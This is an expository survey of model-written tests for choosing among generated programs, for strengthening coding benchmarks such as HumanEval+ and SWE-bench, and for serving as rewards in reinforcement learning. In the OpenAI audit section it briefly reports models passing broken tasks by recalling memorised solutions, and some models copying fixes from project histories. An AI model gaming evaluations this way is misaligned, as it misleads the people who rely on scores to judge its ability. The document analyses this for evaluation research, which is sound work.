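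0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

One test lets through 90% of the faulty programs and ten let through 55%, but a thousand tests still let through 50%.

A model doesn't always misread a task in the same way, so a team might ask it many times and take the majority answer. Voting makes the answer more likely to match the model's most common reading, whether or not that reading is correct. In the shop example, suppose the model reads "free from 50 upward" correctly 60% of the time and as "above 50" the other 40%. If the samples are independent, a majority of 5 answers is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model instead reads it correctly only 40% of the time, the same majorities are right 32% and 2% of the time.

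### How CodeT chooses a program

A model that sometimes writes a correct program can write a hundred of them, and somebody then has to find a good one. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a 2022 model, solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems with a single program, but for 92.1% of the problems at least one of 100 programs was correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used the model's own tests to do the choosing, and later work still compares itself with their method. It has four steps:

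1. The model writes 100 programs from the task description. The researchers first remove any example inputs and outputs, so that the model can't copy them into its tests.
2. The same model writes the tests, up to 500 per problem, without seeing any of the programs.
3. The system runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
4. Each group scores the number of its programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The system picks any program from the group with the highest score.

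The score rewards programs that agree with the tests and with other programs. It relies on the model sampling programs and tests independently, and on wrong programs usually being wrong in different ways, so that they rarely form a large group.

On HumanEval, the method raised the share of problems code-davinci-002 solved from 47.0% to 65.8%, a little over 40% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. The share rose from 58.1% to 67.7% on the basic exercises of MBPP, but only from 0.7% to 2.1% on programming contest problems. The researchers attribute a similar weakness in a later contest experiment to poor tests.

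The second assumption fails when many programs contain the same mistake. Suppose a model writes nine programs for the shop, six with `total > 50` and three with the correct `total >= 50`. It also writes six tests, all with correct expected results. Five of them use totals such as 80 and 20, which every program gets right, and the sixth is "50 gives 0".

| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Programs × tests | √programs × tests |
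|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` (wrong) | 6 | 5 | 30 | 12.2 |
| `total >= 50` (right) | 3 | 6 | 18 | 10.4 |

The wrong group wins 30 to 18, although every test is correct. CodeT's code uses the formula in the last column, which takes the square root of the number of programs because its designers considered passing more tests more important than having more similar programs. The wrong group still wins, and the correct group would need three tests at exactly 50 to win under the square root, or six under the plain product. CodeT keeps duplicate tests, so the outcome depends partly on how often the model writes a test at the boundary.

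Counting tests alone would have chosen correctly here, 6 against 5. Over all of HumanEval, though, it scored 58.4% with code-davinci-002, against CodeT's 65.8%. With the weaker code-cushman-001 it scored 29.9%, against 44.5% for CodeT and 33.5% for picking a program at random. Ranking groups only by the number of programs scored 55.9% with code-davinci-002 and 41.2% with code-cushman-001. The number of similar programs is therefore informative, especially when the model's tests are poor.

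The CodeT paper also shows a real failure of the same kind. The task was to sort a list in ascending or descending order depending on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. Four programs added up the whole list instead of its first and last items, and they passed 138 tests. Three correct programs passed 158. The wrong group wins by 552 to 474 when the number of programs is multiplied by the number of tests passed, and by 276 to about 274 when the square root of the number of programs is used instead.

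With code-cushman-001, the candidates for 53 of the 164 problems included a correct program, but the top-ranked group was wrong. The researchers examined these cases by hand and attributed 20% to ambiguous descriptions, uncovered corner cases, missing import statements and similar issues, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) explains why popular selection rules share this weakness. It shows that several of them, including the rule that picks the program passing the most tests, maximise an estimate of the probability that a program is correct. The estimate comes from the sampled programs and tests, so it can only be as good as the model's understanding of the task.

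### When selection survives wrong tests

Tests don't need to be as reliable for choosing among programs as they do for approving one. If programs are ranked only by the number of tests they pass, a wrong assertion takes one point from every correct program instead of rejecting it outright, and most of the wrong programs usually lose that point too.

Suppose 200 of 500 tests have a wrong expected result. A correct program passes the other 300. An incorrect program scores higher only if it passes more of the 200 faulty tests than it fails of the 300 sound ones. If the 200 errors are unrelated, hardly any program will produce the same wrong values, and the correct program will score highest by a wide margin. But if 60 of the faulty tests come from one misreading of the task, a program with the same misreading that fails only 20 of the sound tests will pass 340, more than the correct program.

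Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, express this idea with one number per test. For test j, let αⱼ be the chance that a correct program passes it and βⱼ the chance that a wrong program passes it. The test's discriminative power is δⱼ = αⱼ − βⱼ. A test that every program passes has a power of zero, even if its expected result is right, and a test that wrong programs pass more often has a negative power. If m is the number of tests, n⁻ the number of wrong programs and δ̄ the average power, then choosing the program that passes the most tests succeeds with probability at least

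1 − n⁻ × exp(−m δ̄² / 2)

With 100 wrong programs and 500 tests, the formula guarantees a success rate above 99% if correct programs are on average 20 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to pass a test. If the average advantage is only 10 points, it guarantees nothing, though the choice may still turn out well. Because only the average advantage matters, the guarantee can hold even if many of the tests are misleading.

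The guarantee also assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent once you know whether it is correct. A shared boundary error breaks this assumption because programs with the error fail the same tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar rule, which pools tests written for each candidate and counts passes, and also has to assume that the pooled tests are independent.

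Sun and colleagues estimate which tests are misleading by comparing each test with the rest. They set one test aside, rank the programs by the remaining tests, and check whether the programs that pass the test they set aside rank higher than those that fail it. Tests that agree with the ranking get more weight. They applied this to about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The better of their two versions chose a correct program for 84.2% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 80.5% for choosing the program that passed the most tests. On HumanEval+, which checks the chosen programs more strictly, the figures were 74.4% and 69.5%. The gains are six and eight problems out of 164.

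The method can't correct a set of tests that favours wrong programs on average. The remaining tests would then rank wrong programs highest, and the method would give a misleading test more weight for agreeing with them. The paper reports that its condition on average test quality holds for most tasks, but the exceptions are likely to include tasks the model misread, where help is most needed.

Other researchers have worked on the same problem of judging programs and tests against each other when neither is known to be correct. Chen (2024), in *B4*, derives the best possible choice of program from the probability of the observed passes and failures. That choice can't be computed exactly, so the method approximates it using prior assumptions about the programs and tests. In the hardest settings, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 50% over the strongest simple rule. *Consistency Meets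 Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests, as CodeT does, but to discard invalid tests when there is no reference solution. If the programs and tests share a mistake, this filter may discard the correct tests.

### What more and better tests add

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, measured how the number of tests affects the choice among candidate programs. One model wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval+ problem, another wrote up to 100 tests, and the researchers selected the program that passed the most tests. More tests improved the choice for every combination of models. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using more of them brought a gain of 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 points for those by the stronger Llama3-70B. The gains were largest on hard problems.

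Writing more tests could also make up for writing worse ones. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B's tests led to much worse choices than Llama3.1-70B's, but with 100 tests the two were about equal. Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller model wrote more varied tests.

They then trained their own generator, CodeRM-8B, and measured how often its tests misjudged programs by Llama3.1-8B.

| Tests by CodeRM-8B | False acceptance | False rejection |
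|---|---|---|
| One test | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| 100 tests, decided by vote | 16.5% | 22.7% |

The vote cut false rejections by about 16 points and raised false acceptances by about 5. When a program must pass every test, adding tests raises false rejections and lowers false acceptances. A program can fail a few tests and still pass a vote, so voting can accept correct programs despite a few wrong assertions, but it can also accept programs with faults that only a few tests reveal.

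In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a much smaller test-writing model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table compares it with earlier methods in the same contest, giving the share of problems for which each method chose a correct program.

| How the program was chosen | Llama3-8B, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini, MBPP+ | GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench |
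|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 82.6% | 71.3% | 34.9% |
| CodeT | 65.2% | 85.5% | 73.3% | 35.1% |
| Most tests passed, tests by Llama3.1-70B | 72.0% | 85.5% | 75.0% | 38.6% |
| Most tests passed, tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.1% | 86.5% | 75.2% | 39.2% |
| Most tests passed, tests by CVeDRL-0.6B | 72.1% | 87.1% | 76.9% | 39.3% |

Generated tests raised the weak program writer's score by about 19 points and the stronger one's by 4 to 6. The better test writers differ from each other by much less. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so each counts for 0.6 points, and CVeDRL leads CodeRM there by less than that. Its clearest lead is 1.7 points on MBPP+, which is six or seven problems. The models that wrote the programs date from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern in the table continues, a stronger model would gain less on easy problems.

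Shi and colleagues report a pass rate for CVeDRL up to 28.97 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's. This figure describes the tests, not the programs chosen with them. On MBPP+, 83.7% of CVeDRL's tests passed, compared with 54.7% of GPT-3.5's. A higher test pass rate doesn't always lead to better program selection. On HumanEval+, 86% of CVeDRL's tests passed and only 33% of CodeRM's, yet the two did equally well at choosing among Llama3-8B's programs (72.14% and 72.13%).

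Part of the reason is that one wrong assertion fails the whole test, and a CodeRM test contains about seven assertions while a CVeDRL test contains between two and three. If errors were independent, a 33% pass rate over seven assertions would mean that roughly 86% of the assertions were right, compared with about 94% for CVeDRL. A test that fails every candidate also leaves the ranking unchanged. The 33% figure may be too low, since Ma and colleagues found that single CodeRM tests rejected correct programs 39% of the time, not 67%.

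CVeDRL needs fewer tests than the other generators. Its results levelled off at about 10 tests per problem, while theirs kept improving as the number approached 100. This is useful because writing tests takes a lot of computation when the problems are long. For that reason, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) cut the number of tests per problem in its CodeT comparison from 500 on HumanEval+ to 100 on LiveCodeBench.

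Unlike CodeT, CodeRM and CVeDRL generate tests from a candidate program as well as the description. A wrong candidate can therefore influence the tests used to judge it, as faulty code did in the experiments on Defects4J. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limited ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

The tests can also come from another source. CodeT gave two weaker open models of the time, CodeGen and InCoder, tests written by code-davinci-002. The share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 36.7% to 47.7% for CodeGen and from 20.6% to 26.8% for InCoder. These tests were better as well as independent of the model writing the programs, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from independence.

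In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) first used tests that no model had written. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model make eight attempts at each problem, chose among them with some of the benchmark's own tests, and kept the other tests for the final evaluation. The smaller model solved more problems than the 32-billion-parameter version did in a single attempt on HumanEval+ (89.4% against 85.1%) and BigCodeBench (62.7% against 56.6%), and about as many on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. The smaller model needed less than a quarter of the memory.

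Galanti and colleagues separate three ways that choosing a program with model-written tests can go wrong. The model may not have produced any correct program, the tests may not distinguish the right programs from the wrong ones, or the selection rule may choose badly even though the tests do distinguish them. The nine shop programs show the third, because "50 gives 0" separated the two groups but choosing by the product still gave the wrong one. Without that test, all nine would have landed in one group, and no selection rule could have helped. On BigCodeBench, the main obstacle was that the tests didn't distinguish the programs. On LiveCodeBench, the model often produced no correct program, even after many attempts.

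## Generated tests added to coding benchmarks

A coding benchmark such as HumanEval is a set of tasks, each with a description, some tests and usually a reference solution. A model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes all the tests, so weak tests inflate scores. To add tests, benchmark builders can ask a model for new inputs and then run the reference solution on them to get the expected outputs, so they don't have to rely on the model for those outputs.

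### Inputs from a model, outputs from a reference solution

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system of this kind called EvalPlus. It handles each HumanEval task in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and a few existing inputs, then suggests about 30 new inputs that should be hard to get right.
2. A program multiplies these inputs by mutating them, which here means changing the input and not the code. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, and removes or repeats an item in a list or a piece of a text. Each new input can itself be mutated, and the program aims for 1,000 of them in an hour.
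3. A contract, which is a line of code such as `assert n > 0`, discards inputs that the task doesn't allow. The researchers wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks.
4. The system runs the reference solution and the program under evaluation on every input, and the program fails if any output differs.

In the shop example, one mutation changes a suggested order of 51 to 50. With that input, the reference solution returns 0 and the faulty function returns 5, which exposes the fault without anyone having to think of the boundary. ChatGPT is too slow and expensive to write every input, but it is good at writing inputs with a special structure, such as palindromes, which a mutation program would rarely produce.

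The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. The new tests caught, for example, a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program had passed all the original tests even though it converted the sorted result to a set, which doesn't keep the order.

| Model (2023) | Solved with the original tests | Solved with the added tests |
|---|---|---|
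| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models. With the added tests, the two open models listed at the bottom of the table also moved ahead of ChatGPT, though WizardCoder leads by only two problems. The table's scores are for one deterministic answer per task. When the researchers sampled answers at random, WizardCoder stayed well behind ChatGPT (54.5% to 62.5%).

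Most of the 764 tests are redundant. Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of added tests that preserved some property of the full suite, then graded GPT-4 with each set.

| Tests used for grading | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus tests that keep the full suite's branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus tests that kill the same mutants of the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
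| Plus tests that catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three sets together | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen for coverage found a fifth of the wrong programs that the full suite found, while tests chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes found four fifths. This suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

### When the reference solution is wrong

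This procedure can only be as reliable as the reference solution. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to all 164 HumanEval tasks, compared them with the originals on the generated inputs, and found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

One of the ten checks whether a date is valid. For the short months it contains this condition:

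```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December 1999. HumanEval's own tests did not expose the defect. After the expansion, a generated test for that date would have used the reference solution's answer as the expected output and failed every correct program. A faulty reference solution can go undetected with a few tests, but with hundreds it will probably cause correct programs to be rejected. HumanEval+ therefore uses the rewritten solutions.

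A second solution exposes slips like this one, but not a misreading that both programmers share. The contracts exclude inputs that the description doesn't cover, such as an order of −10 in the shop example, because the reference solution's output for them is arbitrary.

### Adding tests to SWE-bench

The same procedure is hard to apply to larger programs, such as those in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that takes its tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. An input there may involve a database or a chain of objects, so a program can't produce new ones by adding 1 to a number. In each task, a coding agent, which is a model that can explore a project and edit its files, receives an issue (a bug report or a request) and must write a patch that resolves it. The agent may write its own tests, but only the benchmark's hidden tests count toward the result. These come from the pull request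 that resolved the issue, and the developers' patch, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write complete tests, including the assertions. The model received the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project, chose where to add a new test, and wrote several dozen versions. The system ran each version on the project with the gold patch and again with an agent's patch that had passed the original tests. If a test gave different results for the two patches, two of the researchers read the test and both patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

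The gold patch has a smaller role here than the reference solution has in EvalPlus, because it checks the model's assertions but doesn't produce them. A wrong assertion will usually fail with both patches, so it does no harm. If it fails only with the gold patch, the two reviewers have to catch the error.

One task, from the charting library seaborn, asks for a curve-fitting function that tolerates missing data. The original test removed values from both x and y. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and then raised an error if the lists had different lengths, so it failed GPT-4o's test, in which only x had missing data.

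| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks for which UTBoost found the tests too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, wrong according to the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong according to a repaired log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong by either method | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

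The generated tests did not find all 345 wrongly accepted patches (176 plus 169) on their own. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and its parser misread entries that ran over two lines. Fixing the parser exposed some wrong patches without any new tests, and on SWE-bench Verified it exposed nearly as many as GPT-4o's tests did. The effect on scores was small. Amazon's agent, which led the Verified ranking, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent that had been second.

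SWE-bench Verified is the subset of SWE-bench that 93 professional developers approved for OpenAI in 2024. They looked for unclear issues and for tests that would reject a correct patch, so it's not surprising that some weak tests remained.

### A stronger model and deliberately wrong patches

Yu then led a second project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), with a different group and a stronger model, GPT-5, which sees the gold patch from the start. GPT-5 first writes tests for the issue and rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. It then adds tests for affected lines that no test has run yet. In the last stage, it writes patches that are meant to be wrong but pass the original tests, and models vote on whether each one is wrong or a correct alternative. GPT-5 then writes tests that reject the wrong patches and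 loosens any test that rejects a correct one.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025.

| | UTBoost's tests | SWE-ABS, without 53 doubtful tasks | SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where a new test rejects an accepted patch | 10 | 206 | 251 |
| Patches rejected | 105 (1.0%) | 1,683 (15.2%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
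| Average fall in an agent's score | 0.7 points | 11.2 points | 14.6 points |

The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. GPT-5's initial tests rejected patches on 190 tasks. Extra coverage raised this only to 198, while tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers four programming languages, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

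The system has two steps for removing tests that are too closely tied to the gold patch, but when the researchers read the tests for all 500 tasks, they still found such tests in 53 of them and corrected them by hand. This is the main reason for caution, because a benchmark that had added the tests automatically would have rejected correct patches on some of those tasks. The researchers who judged the remaining tests to be fair had also built the system.

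One of the researchers' examples is debatable. A Django issue asked for a database command to pass the password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 accepted patches don't. Those patches fail when the password is a number, but the issue, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

### When a patch can differ and still be right

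Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, had GPT-4o-mini compare each accepted patch from three agents on SWE-bench Verified with the gold patch and try to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. They found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake. The researchers took 77 of the differing patches and judged each by hand:

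| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Uncertain | 51 (66.2%) |

In half of the 22 certain cases, the patch resolved the issue but broke something else. In one SymPy issue, creating a point under a particular setting wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check under that setting, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

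The 51 uncertain cases are the harder problem, because the people judging had the issue, the gold patch, the project and its tests and still couldn't tell whether the patch was correct. If every differing patch counted as wrong, the three agents' scores would fall by about 17 points. Extrapolating from the certain cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong and that scores were about 6 points too high. SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of accepted patches, which is between that 11% and the 29.6% that differed from the gold patch. It tested different agents, but some of the patches it rejected may well be ones that Wang and colleagues would have called uncertain.

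Some of the missing tests already existed in the projects' own test suites. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's complete test suite, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed it. This check leaves little room for dispute about what the code should do, because the developers had already written the expected results.

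### Tests that demand details the task never stated

Developers' tests can also be too strict. A developer writes a test to check one particular change, so the test may call a new function by the name it has in that change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

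- 35.5% had tests that enforce a detail of the implementation. One issue asked Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task didn't ask for. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
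- 5.1% had other flaws.

In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each one separately. The two audits used different denominators, so their figures of 59.4% and 30% can't be compared directly.

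| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | o3 often failed them | An automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of tasks reviewed | 59.4% | 70% and 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

The "about 30%" for SWE-bench Pro lies between the last two figures. Both shares of the whole set could be too low, because nobody reviewed the remaining tasks. The February audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find strict tests than weak ones. UTBoost and SWE-ABS started from patches that had passed, so they could find only weak tests.

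OpenAI ran both audits, and these benchmarks grade its models, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. But the two worked examples are easy to verify from public code, and the second audit also counted tests that are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agents reported.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, according to OpenAI, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and memorised solutions could explain others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included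 the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. Over-strict tests therefore favour models that have seen the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A strict test is fair if the task states the requirement being tested, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference stating it makes in *SWE-Gate*. They built 303 new repair tasks with a model's help, instead of adding tests to an existing benchmark, and used requirements that reviewers had raised in real pull requests. Each task has a functional test for the bug and a separate test for the reviewer's requirement. In one task, the program must raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the reviewer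 required the message to name the type.

Four models tried every task with and without the requirement in the prompt. Without it, about half of the repairs that passed the functional test failed the other test (346 of 706, calculated from the published rates). With it, 34% failed (221 of 644). For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the failure rate fell from 45% to 30%. A benchmark with hidden requirements would therefore have counted many failures against the models that one more sentence in the task could have prevented, though each model had only one attempt per condition.

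He and colleagues also checked their generated tests more thoroughly than a reference solution alone allows. The test for the requirement must pass with a correct repair and fail with a second repair that fixes the bug but ignores the requirement, which shows that the test catches that particular mistake. Models and then people also looked for tests that enforce something the description doesn't state. But each test was checked against only one correct repair, so another programmer's correct repair could still fail it.

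## Generated tests as rewards in training

Developers also use tests to train models, and a wrong test can then affect the programs that the next model writes.

In reinforcement learning on code, the model receives a task and writes several programs, often eight or sixteen. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs each program on the task's tests. The result becomes the reward, for example 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. A training step then makes programs with an above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO, the method in most of the experiments below, scores attempt i at a task as

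Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task. Only differences between attempts count, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same reward.

### What a model learns from a wrong test

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the shop, three correct and five that wrongly use `total > 50`. The tests are "80 gives 0" and "20 gives 5", plus at most one other. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes them all.

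| Added test | Reward for correct programs | Reward for faulty programs | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | None |
| 50 gives 0 (fault-revealing) | 1 | 0 | Correct programs become more likely |
| 30 gives 0 (invalid) | 0 | 0 | None |
| 50 gives 5 (fault-enforcing) | 0 | 1 | Faulty programs become more likely |

With the fault-enforcing test, the formula gives each faulty program +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. The invalid test only wastes the computation spent on the task.

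False acceptance does no harm in the first row because all eight programs get the same reward. If one of them charged 5 on every order, it would fail "80 gives 0", and training would make the other seven more likely, including those with the boundary error. Errors that a test set misses tend to become more common during training, because wrong programs that pass still earn a reward.

Random errors do much less harm than systematic ones. If tests randomly reject a share r of correct programs and accept a share a of wrong ones, a correct program earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, a difference of 1 − r − a. With both rates at 20%, correct programs still earn 0.6 more, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training with deliberately corrupted test results, where the errors are redrawn each time a task comes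 up. Its title suggests that training still works under these conditions.

A wrong test in a real training set stays with its task and misjudges the same kind of program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the false acceptances in existing test suites and describes them as persistent in this way. It cites an audit of two public collections in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. It also reports a training experiment that bounded the average effect of these errors on tasks outside the training set, but did not show that there was no effect.

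### Forty tests for one program

Suppose a program must pass 40 tests to earn the reward. Each test is invalid with probability p, and an invalid test rejects every correct program. If the errors are independent, a correct program passes all 40 with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰.

| Share of tests that are invalid | Chance that a correct program passes all 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

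Since the tests don't change between attempts, these figures describe tasks rather than single attempts. If 10% of tests are invalid, a correct program could earn the reward on one or two tasks in a hundred, and on the others it would fail every time the model wrote it.

Real errors are spread less evenly, because one cause often makes many tests for the same problem invalid. The test generator may have overlooked a rule about the input, or the tests may accept only one of several right answers. Suppose half of the problems have 0.1% invalid tests and the other half have 19.9%. The average is still 10%, but a correct program now passes every test on 48% of problems. If all the invalid tests were in a tenth of the problems, it would pass every test on 90%.

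*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found this kind of clustering in SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks for training agents. In its sample, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Dropping every task that a model never solves is therefore a simple way to remove most of the broken ones, but it also removes some that are merely hard.

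### CodeContests and its successors

Most training of this kind uses programming contest problems, which have clear statements and thousands of solutions by contestants. Contest websites rarely publish their tests, so the builders of training sets must make their own. In 2022, DeepMind released an early large set, CodeContests, with AlphaCode, its system for contest programming. DeepMind produced extra tests for the set by mutating existing inputs.

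Mutating test inputs works for code that computes a purchase total, but it often breaks the rules of a contest problem. For example, a problem may give a set of tasks, some of which must come before others, and ask for a valid order. If a mutation requires two tasks to each come before the other, no valid order exists and the expected output is meaningless.

In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced these tests using two language-model agents. The first writes a generator, a program that produces inputs, and about 20 commands that run it for small, large and awkward cases. The second writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. If an input fails, the first agent gets the error message and revises its generator. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs, as in HumanEval+.

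A third agent writes checkers for problems with several correct answers, which make up about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest website. Without a checker, a test that stores one correct answer rejects all the other correct ones.

When Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests, only 67.1% passed. All the tests in CodeContests+ pass, but they had to pass the same validators to be included, so the 100% pass rate doesn't show that every test is valid.

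Their comparison with contestants' programs is better evidence. They took 1.72 million submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, for 10,166 problems. For each problem, they measured the share of correct programs that the tests accepted and the share of incorrect programs that the tests rejected. In the original CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems accepted at most 10% of the correct programs while rejecting at least 90% of the incorrect ones. This is also evidence that invalid tests are concentrated in some problems. If a third of the roughly 100 tests for every problem had been invalid, practically no problem would have been usable.

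Nearly twice as many problems score at least 90% on both measures in CodeContests+ as in the original CodeContests. Even the smallest version of CodeContests+, with 25 tests per problem instead of about 100, has over 80% more such problems than the original.

The effect on a trained model was much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen2.5-32B on the old and the new tests, with a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise, and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench.

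| LiveCodeBench problems | Trained on CodeContests | Trained on CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

A gain of one to three points seems small given how many problems were repaired. One likely reason is that an impossible problem gives every attempt the same reward. DAPO, the GRPO variant used for training, also skips tasks on which all attempts pass or all fail, so the broken problems probably did little harm.

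### How often HardTests accepts the right programs

In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems, at about 23 cents per problem. They had the model write programs that generate inputs, and added two kinds of input that random generation tends to miss.

Some problems ask for "Yes" or "No", and nearly every random input may give "No", so a program that always prints "No" would pass. For these problems, the model writes a separate generator for each possible answer. It also writes generators for inputs meant to break possible flawed solutions, especially ones that are correct but too slow. Of the wrong programs that three models wrote for the study, 30% failed because they ran out of time, compared with 15% of the wrong human submissions. A short test that the model writes out directly can't catch a slow program, since it may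 take an input of 100,000 numbers to make the program run out of time.

The expected outputs come from up to eight human solutions per problem. The pipeline accepts the outputs of two solutions only if they agree on more than 90% of the inputs. It failed on 18% of the problems it attempted, most often because every supposedly correct solution was wrong (6.6%).

He and colleagues compared their tests with those of CodeContests and TACO, a set whose inputs a language model wrote directly. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs that the tests accepted. The second is the share of accepted programs that were correct. It differs from the share of wrong programs rejected because it also depends on how many of the programs were wrong.

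| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79%, 61% | 86%, 52% | 92%, 79% |
| GPT-4o | 75%, 88% | 89%, 85% | 96%, 93% |
| People | 81%, 81% | 86%, 78% | 93%, 79% |

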